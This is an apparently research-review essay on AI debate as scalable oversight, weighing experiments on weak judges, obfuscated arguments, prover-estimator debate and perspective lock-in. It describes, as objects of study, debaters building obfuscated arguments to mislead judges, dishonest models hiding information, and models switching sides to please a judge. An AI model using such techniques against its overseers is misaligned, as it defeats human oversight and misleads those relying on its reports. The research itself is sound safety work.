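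*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) gave a less favorable account of the judges. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The update says that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge mostly rubber-stamping its opinion. Part of the drop must come from the questions, because those the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a judge can work carefully through the critic's example without looking for errors elsewhere.

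Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In both unsuccessful pairings, neither condition was met, so the experiment cannot show whether a diligent judge would gain from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would gain from a much better critic.

The critic in this setup also need not oppose the proposer. One researcher replied to the June update that the setup is closer to a grader with extra steps than to adversarial debate, and that scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial kind. A judge who does well by following a critic that tries to be accurate could do badly when the critic tries to win.

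### Mathematics, where the defence did the harm

The June update added mathematics problems with three of the same pairings. The scores are macro-F1.

| Debater / judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

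Full debate beat consultancy in every row, and the difference was significant in the first two. But in the second and third rows, the judge did at least as well when it saw only the answer. The gpt-oss judge lost almost seven points when the proposer defended its solution and regained nearly all of them when a critic joined in. An overseer could have avoided that loss by not asking for a defence. Only the larger Qwen pairing showed a clear gain from full debate over seeing the answer alone.

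The same reader also asked whether macro-F1 makes debate look better than it is by penalising judges who nearly always agree. When Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, debate still had a significant advantage over consultancy, of 6 to 14 percentage points, in five of the eight combinations of task and pairing. The recalculation doesn't settle how debate compares with the bare answer.

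### Two debaters who are both wrong

Elasky and Nakasako had reported much worse results in February 2026. Their participants also generated their own answers, and in half of the conditions two proposers each wrote a solution and argued for it. The judge could accept both solutions, only one or neither. The stronger models were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and their judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. The tasks were Python programming (BigCodeBench+) and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI.

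Across 16 conditions, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and did better in one. It did better on the grid puzzles, in a format with one proposer and a critic, when each debater wrote four versions of a speech and submitted the highest-scoring one. The judge was then 80.1% accurate after debates and 75.0% after consultancy. With only one version of each speech, the judge was 72.6% accurate after debates and 78.0% after consultancy. Showing the judge the solutions without any speeches worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

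The worst failures came when both proposers were wrong. On the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge was right about such pairs 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Its overall false acceptance rate was 30% with no speeches, 39% with two separate advisers and 90% with two debaters. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave without speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

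Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. That inference is sound in most debate experiments, because the researchers supply two answers and exactly one is correct, so proof that Alice is wrong is also proof that Bob is right. But if both answers can be wrong, Bob may refute Alice perfectly and still have a bad answer. A judge who counts the refutation in Bob's favor will then approve his answer. This problem doesn't arise in the same form with one proposer and a critic, because the critic has no rival answer for the judge to approve.

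Elasky and colleagues later offered a different explanation for the 90% figure, blaming errors in the programming benchmark. The instructions for one task asked for a series of dates between two endpoints, including both endpoints. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge approved them and the test failed them. This would count as two false acceptances, though the judge had read the instructions correctly.

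Faulty tests in the programming benchmark probably explain some of the drop in accuracy, but not all of it. Debate lowered accuracy significantly in six of the eight comparisons with two proposers. Only four of the eight used the programming benchmark, so at least two of the significant drops came from the grid puzzles, which didn't use those tests.

### How capable the judge has to be

Debate may add little if the judge is too weak to use a critic or strong enough to do without one. Elasky and colleagues tested the second case by replacing the judge in their larger Qwen pairing with a model as large as the debaters, keeping the transcripts the same. With the larger judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 after debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 0.14 to 0.03.

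The gain from debate also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions when it had no critic. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge's gain from debate fell from 0.14 to 0.07, and the larger judge's gain was 0.02 and no longer significant. Elasky and colleagues treat 0.07 as the more dependable estimate for the smaller judge's pairing.

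Scalable oversight is meant for judges who remain less capable than the systems they oversee, so it isn't in itself a flaw that the benefit of debate fades as the judge catches up. It is more worrying that the weakest judges in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues gained nothing from debate over their respective baselines, because an overseer cannot assume that people will always be capable enough to benefit.

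A judge's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether debate will improve it. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Before the debates, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3%. After the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%, a significant gain, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

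Human judges in the same study did improve after reading a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Initial accuracy was so low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Even after the debates, accuracy was only about eight points above chance. The result is still encouraging because the judges were outside their own field and had no access to the answer, and Irving and colleagues designed debate for judges in that position.

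### When the judge can check only a few facts

A judge who cannot read the source may still be able to check a few claims. Those checks could improve the verdict or make it worse.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a company handled a product recall well. The honest debater says that the company promptly recalled the product in March. The judge sends this claim to a fact-checker with access to the company's records. The records confirm the date but don't show whether the recall was prompt, so the checker answers "no", and the judge stops trusting the honest debater. The opponent correctly states when the company was founded. If the judge checks that claim, the checker answers "yes", and the opponent seems reliable even though the founding date is irrelevant to the recall.

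This argument assumes that the judge has few checks and chooses them badly. It also assumes either that the checker sometimes treats an unmentioned detail as false, or that the judge takes one confirmed statement as support for a whole argument. A checker that could answer "not in the records" would avoid the first error. A judge who worked out which fact would change the verdict, and checked only that, would avoid much of the second. A judge with enough checks nearly has the source itself, and the experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that such a judge would do best simply to read it.

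### What the comparison leaves out

Some of debate's lead over consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measures how much by testing double consultancy, in which the judge hears two advisers who do not debate.

| Questions | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
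| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beats a single adviser by nine points on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, almost all of that gain comes from having a second adviser. On the hard questions, the second adviser adds a little over five points and the debate itself adds almost four.

A second adviser was much less useful in Elasky and colleagues' code experiments. It made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.64 with the smaller one. A second adviser seems to help when it gives the judge a reason to doubt the first. In these experiments, each adviser wrote and defended its own program, so the judge heard more advocacy but might never hear an objection.

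A low baseline can also make debate look good. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports tests of weak judges on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges scored 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate, but tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have scored about 50%. The debate showed the judges which two answers to consider but, on average, did not help them choose between the two. They scored 57.0% with two separate advisers and 62.1% with advisers who could change their minds during the discussion. Always believing the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, though an overseer would have to know which model that was.

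Elasky and colleagues' judges were more accurate than they would have been if they had simply approved every program. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, approving everything would have been right 73.7% of the time. The judge was 78.3% accurate when it saw only the program, 80.5% after consultancy and 87.9% after a debate. In the gpt-oss pairing, approving everything would have been right 67.7% of the time. Debate barely changed that judge's accuracy, which was 83.3% from the program alone and 83.1% after a full debate.

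## Assigning opposed roles: the argument for it and where it fails

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope two well-trained debaters will both tell the truth, because a lie would lose to a good reply.

### The premises of the argument

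Suppose the blue side defends a wrong answer. For red to win by exposing the error, four things have to be true:

- The rules reward each debater for exposing the other's errors.
- A debater about as capable as its opponent can find the flaw.
- The debater can trace the flaw to a step small enough for the judge to check.
- The judge recognises the flaw in that step.

Small weaknesses at each step compound. If red found the flaw in 90% of wrong answers, could trace 90% of those flaws to a checkable step, and the judge recognised 90% of the flaws red traced, the debate would catch only 73% of the errors. The argument must also hold when the answer is right and red raises a false objection. Blue then has to find the flaw in the objection and show it to the judge.

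The reward is the easiest part to arrange. In a zero-sum game, the debaters cannot both gain by going easy on each other, even over a long series of debates. But the reward goes to whoever wins the verdict, and clever rhetoric may work as well as exposing a real flaw. Many experiments also offer no reward and instead tell a model which side to take, which works only if the model follows the instruction.

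Tracing a flaw to a checkable step can work well when the dispute is about something concrete. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Red says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Blue goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right, and red disputes a single line, which calls a function from an outside library. Blue cites the library's documentation, and red replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

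Some knowledge is hard to break into steps. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems. They point out that an expert is often justified in being 90% sure of an answer, perhaps from having seen many similar problems, without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Dishonest debaters also made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The proposed remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what happened later, so it can't adapt its answer accordingly.

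Judges recruited online also gave poor verdicts, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly, so the researchers introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, to ensure that the real problems were still too hard for them. Screening could improve the judges, but Barnes and Christiano found no such fix for flaws that the debaters could not locate.

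### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose a debater wants to argue that 8,633 is prime, when it is actually 89 × 97. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 93. The debater therefore makes four claims: no factor from 2 to 24, none from 25 to 47, none from 48 to 70 and none from 71 to 92. Only the last claim is false, because 89 is in that range.

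With a number this small, the opponent can find 89 by trying every candidate, but if the number is hundreds of digits long, both debaters may be unable to find a factor. The Miller–Rabin test can still quickly show that such a number isn't prime without revealing a factor, so both debaters know that one of the four claims is false without knowing which. If the opponent guesses, it will be right one time in four, and the first debater can split the chosen range into four again. After five rounds, the opponent will have picked the false claim every time in only about one debate in a thousand.

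Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. A short piece of logic shows how to build one for any false claim $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that nobody can judge better than by tossing a coin, and asserts both

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad A \Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is false, the first assertion is wrong. If $A$ is true, the second is wrong, because it leads from something true to something false. So exactly one of the two is wrong, with even odds for each. The debater can split both in a similar way, using new statements. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false.

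If the judge defends against this by distrusting any argument whose critic is sure it contains a flaw, a dishonest critic can discredit a long, correct argument by claiming to be sure. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, one debater will say it probably has a flaw, the other will say it probably doesn't, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime-number trick would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, so failing to find any proves little. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked much like honest ones, and the researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments could also be long. Two that they worked out had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in, and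 the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to reach the right verdict.

This is good evidence that people can build such arguments, but the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They still concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if a random search would probably reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make its conclusion false.

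### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by not letting a debater make sweeping claims and fill in the details later. In its simplest form, their protocol has three steps:

1. Blue writes out its entire reasoning as a series of small steps, each of which a person could judge.
2. Red goes through the steps and names one that it says is wrong.
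3. The judge checks that step, looking only at the earlier steps it depends on.

"Doubly efficient" means efficient for both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is.

The prime-number trick fails under these rules. Blue can no longer simply say that there is no factor from 71 to 92, and has to write out a division for each candidate. Red can then check the divisions with about as much effort as blue spent writing them, and will find the false one at 89. For a number hundreds of digits long, the list of divisions is too long to write, so blue cannot make the argument.

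Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. In training, a human judge would read only the few sentences of each contract that the debaters disagreed about. Once the trained model is in use, the debate still runs but without a human judge, and the user trusts the answer unless red points out a flaw.

The drawback is that blue must be able to write everything down. For a program, this means documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be impossible. An AI may reach an answer in a few steps that another AI can follow, while the version a person could follow is far too long to produce. The debaters could then expand only selected parts of the argument, which would make obfuscation possible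 again.

It is also unclear how often this kind of checking needs an opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce competition because the best-known theorems about checking a single prover fail when the computation relies on a black box, which in their model stands for human judgment. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-prover protocols for such computations.

### Letting the critic be unsure

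In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), Alice, the prover, again makes the argument piece by piece, but red no longer has to say where the flaw is. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each piece is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer being yes. The more probable Bob considers Alice's answer, the more likely she is to receive a small starting reward.
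2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and the two repeat the process for that subclaim with higher stakes.
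5. In the last round, the judge rules on a claim small enough to check, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. If Alice says that a very long number is prime, Bob can run the quick test and give her answer a probability near zero, so she is unlikely to get the starting reward. She then makes her four claims about ranges. Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four she is right and gains 0.25, and once in four she is wrong and loses 0.75. On average she gains

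$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.$$

When Bob had to name the false range, he lost three times out of four. Now he loses nothing on average by admitting that he doesn't know.

This leniency lets Bob express a little doubt about every subclaim, which makes things harder for an honest Alice. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the probability that its conclusion is wrong is never more than $\rho\epsilon$. A chain of ten steps that all have to be right has $\rho = 10$, because the ten small doubts can add up. A conclusion drawn from a large body of evidence can be more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

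Stability also determines how much training the protocol needs. If red guesses which of $q$ subclaims to attack in each of $d$ rounds, it takes about $q^d$ debates to catch a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of $\rho^d$. With ten subclaims and three rounds, guessing takes about 1,000 debates, while prover-estimator debate takes about 64 if $\rho$ is 4. For a chain in which every step matters, $\rho$ equals $q$ and prover-estimator debate has no advantage over guessing.

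Alice must also be able to correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. If her only argument for a right answer is unstable, she will tend to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot separate true unstable arguments from false ones, and their guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. This limitation makes mathematical proofs a poor fit, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give such proofs in a form a computer can check.

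The proof has two practical limits. First, the bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. Second, the proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody would have in a real case, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him.

The main theorem has also changed since 2025. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now co-authors, found and corrected an error in the original version's definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

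### Arguing for a side the model rejects

The theory assumes that each debater will make the best case for its side, but a model may argue less well for an answer it would reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with questions that have no agreed answer. They point out that most debate experiments make one side defend a wrong answer, but that debater is lying only if it believes the answer is false. A debater that believes the wrong answer may argue just as well as its opponent.

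The researchers began with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

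To see which side the models would choose, the researchers described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty first might be told that the judge valued revenge. The models often switched to the side this judge seemed to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often when they were the judge's only adviser, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they faced an opponent. The described judge was fictional, since the actual judge had instructions to be objective.

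In the simultaneous debates, every model argued both sides against every other model, and the judge saw each debate in both orders. (The study also ran sequential debates, which usually favoured the second speaker.) The researchers rated the models with a version of Elo, the chess rating system. o3 had the highest rating, +110.7, and won more than 70% of its debates. Claude Sonnet 4 was second at +12.9, and the other two models were below zero. All four had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, and this pattern also appeared when they were single advisers.

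However, GPT-5 consistently preferred the arguments that models made against their own beliefs to those the same models made for them, especially for clarity and relevance. It compared the arguments without being told which side the model believed. The arguments against the model's belief also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

Carro and colleagues take the win rates as support for the truth advantage. They suggest the quality ratings may reflect the extra effort of lying, which often leads people to tell longer and more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether this applies to AI models.

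A simpler possibility is that the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions. The judge saw each question 24 times in the simultaneous debates and on average chose the same side 84.5% of the time, which suggests that its own opinion mattered a great deal. If the debaters tended to share that opinion, a debater arguing for its own belief would usually be arguing for the judge's too, and could win more often even with worse arguments. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't remove this effect.

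If belief does make a debater more persuasive, assigned roles work as designers want when both debaters know the truth, because the one assigned the false answer is at a disadvantage. But if both share a mistaken belief, the one assigned the correct answer is at a disadvantage instead. Letting models choose their sides can also fail, since both may pick whichever side the judge seems to believe. Assigning roles at least guarantees that someone argues for the other side.

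### When the opposition is only nominal

Some models don't take up an adversarial role at all. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had AI models draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played six or seven characters, who made proposals, discussed them and voted. Half the sessions included the "Hegemon", a character meant to oppose the others.

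When a model from Z-AI played the Hegemon, it voted against 94% of the provisions. The Hegemons played by Mistral and Elephant, two of the six model families, never voted against anything. Their opening proposals already looked like those of the cooperative characters, so they had not given in to pressure from the group. A designer who wants a real opponent should therefore check the first speech, and cannot rely on shorter debates to prevent the problem.

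Even the Hegemons who did oppose the others had no measurable effect on the constitutions. Each had only one of six votes and could never block a provision, whereas an objection in a judged debate can decide the result if it persuades the judge. If the debate is part of training, the debaters are also rewarded for winning, so characters who are only prompted, as in the drafting exercise, may abandon their roles more easily. But debaters can abandon their roles too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* cites earlier work reporting that models trained with human feedback often refuse to argue for wrong answers.

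Models can also keep to their opposed roles and still miss the same things. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. Each copy read a claim and some evidence, decided whether the evidence supported the claim, and could revise its decision after seeing the others' arguments. A fixed rule then combined the three decisions, usually by majority.

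Ji measured the correlation between the copies' errors, which is 1 when two copies are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 when their errors are unrelated. The correlation between the skeptic and the advocate, the two most opposed roles, ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across six datasets. It was lowest on checking claims against Wikipedia passages and highest on items that joined four such claims together. Telling a model to be skeptical therefore gave a fairly independent check on some tasks but almost no independence on others.

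Rewriting the prompts did not solve this. The panel got 49 of the 120 test items wrong with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives. Second-round arguments added little to what the copies had already said. The study doesn't show whether a panel is better or worse than one copy of GPT-5.5, because its single judge was GPT-5 mini.

These copies were not competing, and a critic rewarded for winning might search harder. But if blue makes a mistake that red can't detect, no reward will make red point it out. Barnes and Christiano are mainly concerned with a different danger, that a model hides information it has. A copy of the same model is a natural opponent in that case, since it probably has the same information. A different model or different evidence would probably help more with catching honest mistakes.

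### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

Organisations have long used devil's advocates, people asked to argue against a plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared them with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also thought it should be low. A third person either agreed or argued for high compensation. The dissent was either that person's real opinion or a role the experimenter had assigned.

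All the arguments were scripted, and the devil's advocate and the real dissenter used the same words. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further reasons for their original view, whereas earlier research had found that real dissent leads people to consider alternatives.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the view being argued, one known to hold the opposite view, and one whose real view was unknown. It measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the real dissenter was more effective than any of the devil's advocates. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who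 truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that it is impossible to argue properly with a person who is pretending.

Formal dissent can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a group weighs a plan against a counterplan. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer. Neither method involved a real dissenter, so the result doesn't contradict Nemeth's.

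In the compensation experiment, the words were identical, so the effect depended on what the listeners believed about the speaker. A judge who knows that red was told to object may likewise take its objections less seriously. This is a particular risk when red attacks a single answer, because when both debaters have assigned sides, the judge has the same reason to discount each of them. A critic who is free to agree, like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, gives the judge more reason to take its objections seriously. But Nemeth and her colleagues studied how people think in a group, not how accurately a judge decides between two cases, and the critic's sincerity matters less when the judge can check the objection.

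### Letting the advisers agree

If assigned opposition is sometimes hollow, the advisers could instead try to settle the question together, as in the protocol from *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Each adviser must identify the point on which the disagreement depends before deciding whether to change its answer. The discussion ends when the two agree or after five turns.

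Across three question sets, the protocol beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was significant in eight.

| Advisers | Judge | Two separate advisers | Debate | Agreement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini | 61.9% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 56.8% | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | GPT-4o mini | 56.9% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
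| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Gemma-3-4B | 52.4% | 44.8% | 67.8% |

With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, cooperation was far better than either debate or showing the judge two separate opinions. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it beat debate but did no better than separate opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 alone was right on 64.4% of these questions, so the discussion often turned a right answer into a wrong one.

When the advisers were allowed to cooperate, the choice of judge made almost no difference. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the remaining errors were therefore wrong answers that the advisers had agreed on. Their stated confidence did little to reveal these errors, because it was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

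A judge who accepts nearly everything is harmless only if the advisers are honest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes that they are, and says that debate would be similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. The experiments did not test that claim, and there is reason to doubt it. If one adviser lies and persuades the other, the judge hears only the lie. In a debate, the honest side cannot concede, so the judge at least hears the objection.

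Whether cooperation helps also depends on how capable the models are. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model discussed whether a Japanese law supported a given conclusion. With one larger model, Qwen3-30B, requiring the copies to agree gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% when they voted at the end and 80.9% for a single copy. With the small Llama3.1-8B, the ranking was reversed, with 64.5% for agreement, 68.5% for voting and 71.9% for a single copy, because the copies endorsed each other's mistakes. Longer discussions also made the results worse for another small model, Qwen3-8B.

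## Perspective lock-in and role rotation

In perspective lock-in, a debater becomes increasingly committed to the side it has been arguing. Models that discuss a question together sometimes have the opposite problem and give up their positions too easily.

In a judged debate, a debater that convinces itself of its own side need not do any harm. A barrister may come to believe in a client's innocence, but the jury still decides. Most debates also require each debater to keep defending its side, so one that has convinced itself may act much like one that hasn't.

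Lock-in does harm when the debater has a task besides arguing, such as voting on the answer. Suppose three copies of a model debate two answers, with two copies assigned to A and one to B, and all three then vote. If each copy has come to believe its own case, A wins two to one because of how the experimenter assigned the sides, whether or not A is right.

A similar problem arises if a model attacks an answer and later judges it, or if a protocol relies on debaters to report their own confidence. If two opponents each put their chance of being right at 80%, and exactly one of them is right, their estimates add up to 160% instead of 100%. A judge who saw only one estimate would be badly misled. Lock-in also undermines protocols that let advisers concede, because those only work if an adviser can still notice that it is losing.

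### People who argue for an assigned side

The best evidence of lock-in among humans comes from competitive debating. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a topical motion. People who choose their side usually believe in it already, but when sides are assigned at random, any consistent difference in belief between the two groups must come from the assignment.

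The debaters learned which side they had drawn only shortly before the debate, but their factual beliefs still moved towards that side and they became more confident in it. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the study, also reports a change in attitudes, measured by the debaters' willingness to donate money.

The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side. They also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, which suggests that the debaters' answers were at least partly sincere.

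The shift was already there before the debates began, so preparing a case seems to be enough to cause it. Keeping debates short is therefore unlikely to prevent lock-in. Someone who has just prepared one side is also a poor choice to judge the question, even if they never spoke.

### What discussion changes in a model's position

Debates between models offer less direct evidence, because most studies measure whether the models change their answers rather than whether arguing for a side makes them believe it.

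Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys in groups of two or three. The models first answered independently and then replied to each other. With each reply, a model also recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now favoured. The other models saw only the reply. For each turn, the researcher told the model to look for common ground, told it to test the other's position hard, or gave no instruction about tone.

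The tone had a large effect on what the models said but much less on which option they chose. With the friendly instruction, they strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% with the hostile one. In debates between two models, a model switched options in about 4% to 5% of turns. Over a whole discussion, models ended with their initial option in 92% to 97% of cases.

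A model that keeps its answer may be resisting persuasion, or it may have been given no reason to change. Without instructions about tone, the models strongly agreed with most messages they received, so many of these discussions contained little real opposition. There was also no correct answer to find.

Qian therefore ran a further test in which one model was privately instructed to oppose the message it was answering. The model that received the objection changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in discussions without the instruction. Opposition did weaken Qwen3.8-27B's support for its own reasoning. It rated its earlier statement 6.76 out of 7 after reading neutral filler and 5.54 after reading the forced objection. Inkling, the only other model Qian could measure this way, hardly changed its rating.

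Another of Qian's measurements comes closer to measuring lock-in. When Qwen3.8-27B had seen only the question, it assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it would later hold. Once its own answer was part of the conversation, that probability rose to 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. After that, the probabilities barely changed, even when the other model pushed back.

Qian attributes the jump to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate. Attachment to that answer may not explain the whole jump, though. The models reasoned before answering in the discussion, but the researcher switched their reasoning off when measuring the probabilities. A model that sees its earlier answer may be relying on reasoning it has already done, as a person might trust a sum they worked out ten minutes ago.

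If the commitment does come from the conversation, a designer can avoid it by having a fresh copy of the model judge the question, which isn't possible with a human debater. The designer can show the copy the transcript without saying which speeches were the model's. The copy won't have the debater's history, though it may still recognise the model's style or share the debater's original opinion.

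Models change their minds much more when a question has a definite answer. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), groups of models worked on logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. The models discussed one character at a time, revised their answers and then voted. The groups completely solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before the discussion and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%.

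The models' reasoning ability influenced the results most, but group pressure also affected whether they corrected their mistakes. A model that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When it began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. The models voted on the final answer, so their failure to change wrong answers directly affected the result.

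Wu and colleagues also found that models in the minority kept a right answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one. They interpret this as a bias towards the first answer. But a model that reasons well would also keep its right answers, and it will fail to correct some wrong ones because the puzzle is too hard for it. A clearer test would compare how often a model keeps its own answer with how often it keeps the same answer when told that another model gave it.

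### Five practices called rotation

People use "role rotation" for at least five different practices, only one of which is meant to counter perspective lock-in.

| Practice | What changes | Error it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging answers | Each debater defends answer A in one debate and answer B in another | The better debater wins with whichever answer it happens to have |
| Order swap | The judge sees the same arguments with the speaking positions exchanged | The judge favours whoever speaks first or last |
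| Switching sides mid-debate | Each debater drops its answer partway through and defends the other | Debaters become attached to one side |
| Rotating functions | Models take turns as proposer, critic and judge | One model's weakness at a function affects every verdict |
| Training in both roles | One model learns to argue both sides | One side becomes much more capable than the other |

Exchanging answers requires a second debate, because the debaters have to write new speeches. An order swap can reuse the old speeches and needs only a second judgment. Neither reduces lock-in. If Alice defends A throughout one debate and B throughout another, she can become attached to A in the first and to B in the second.

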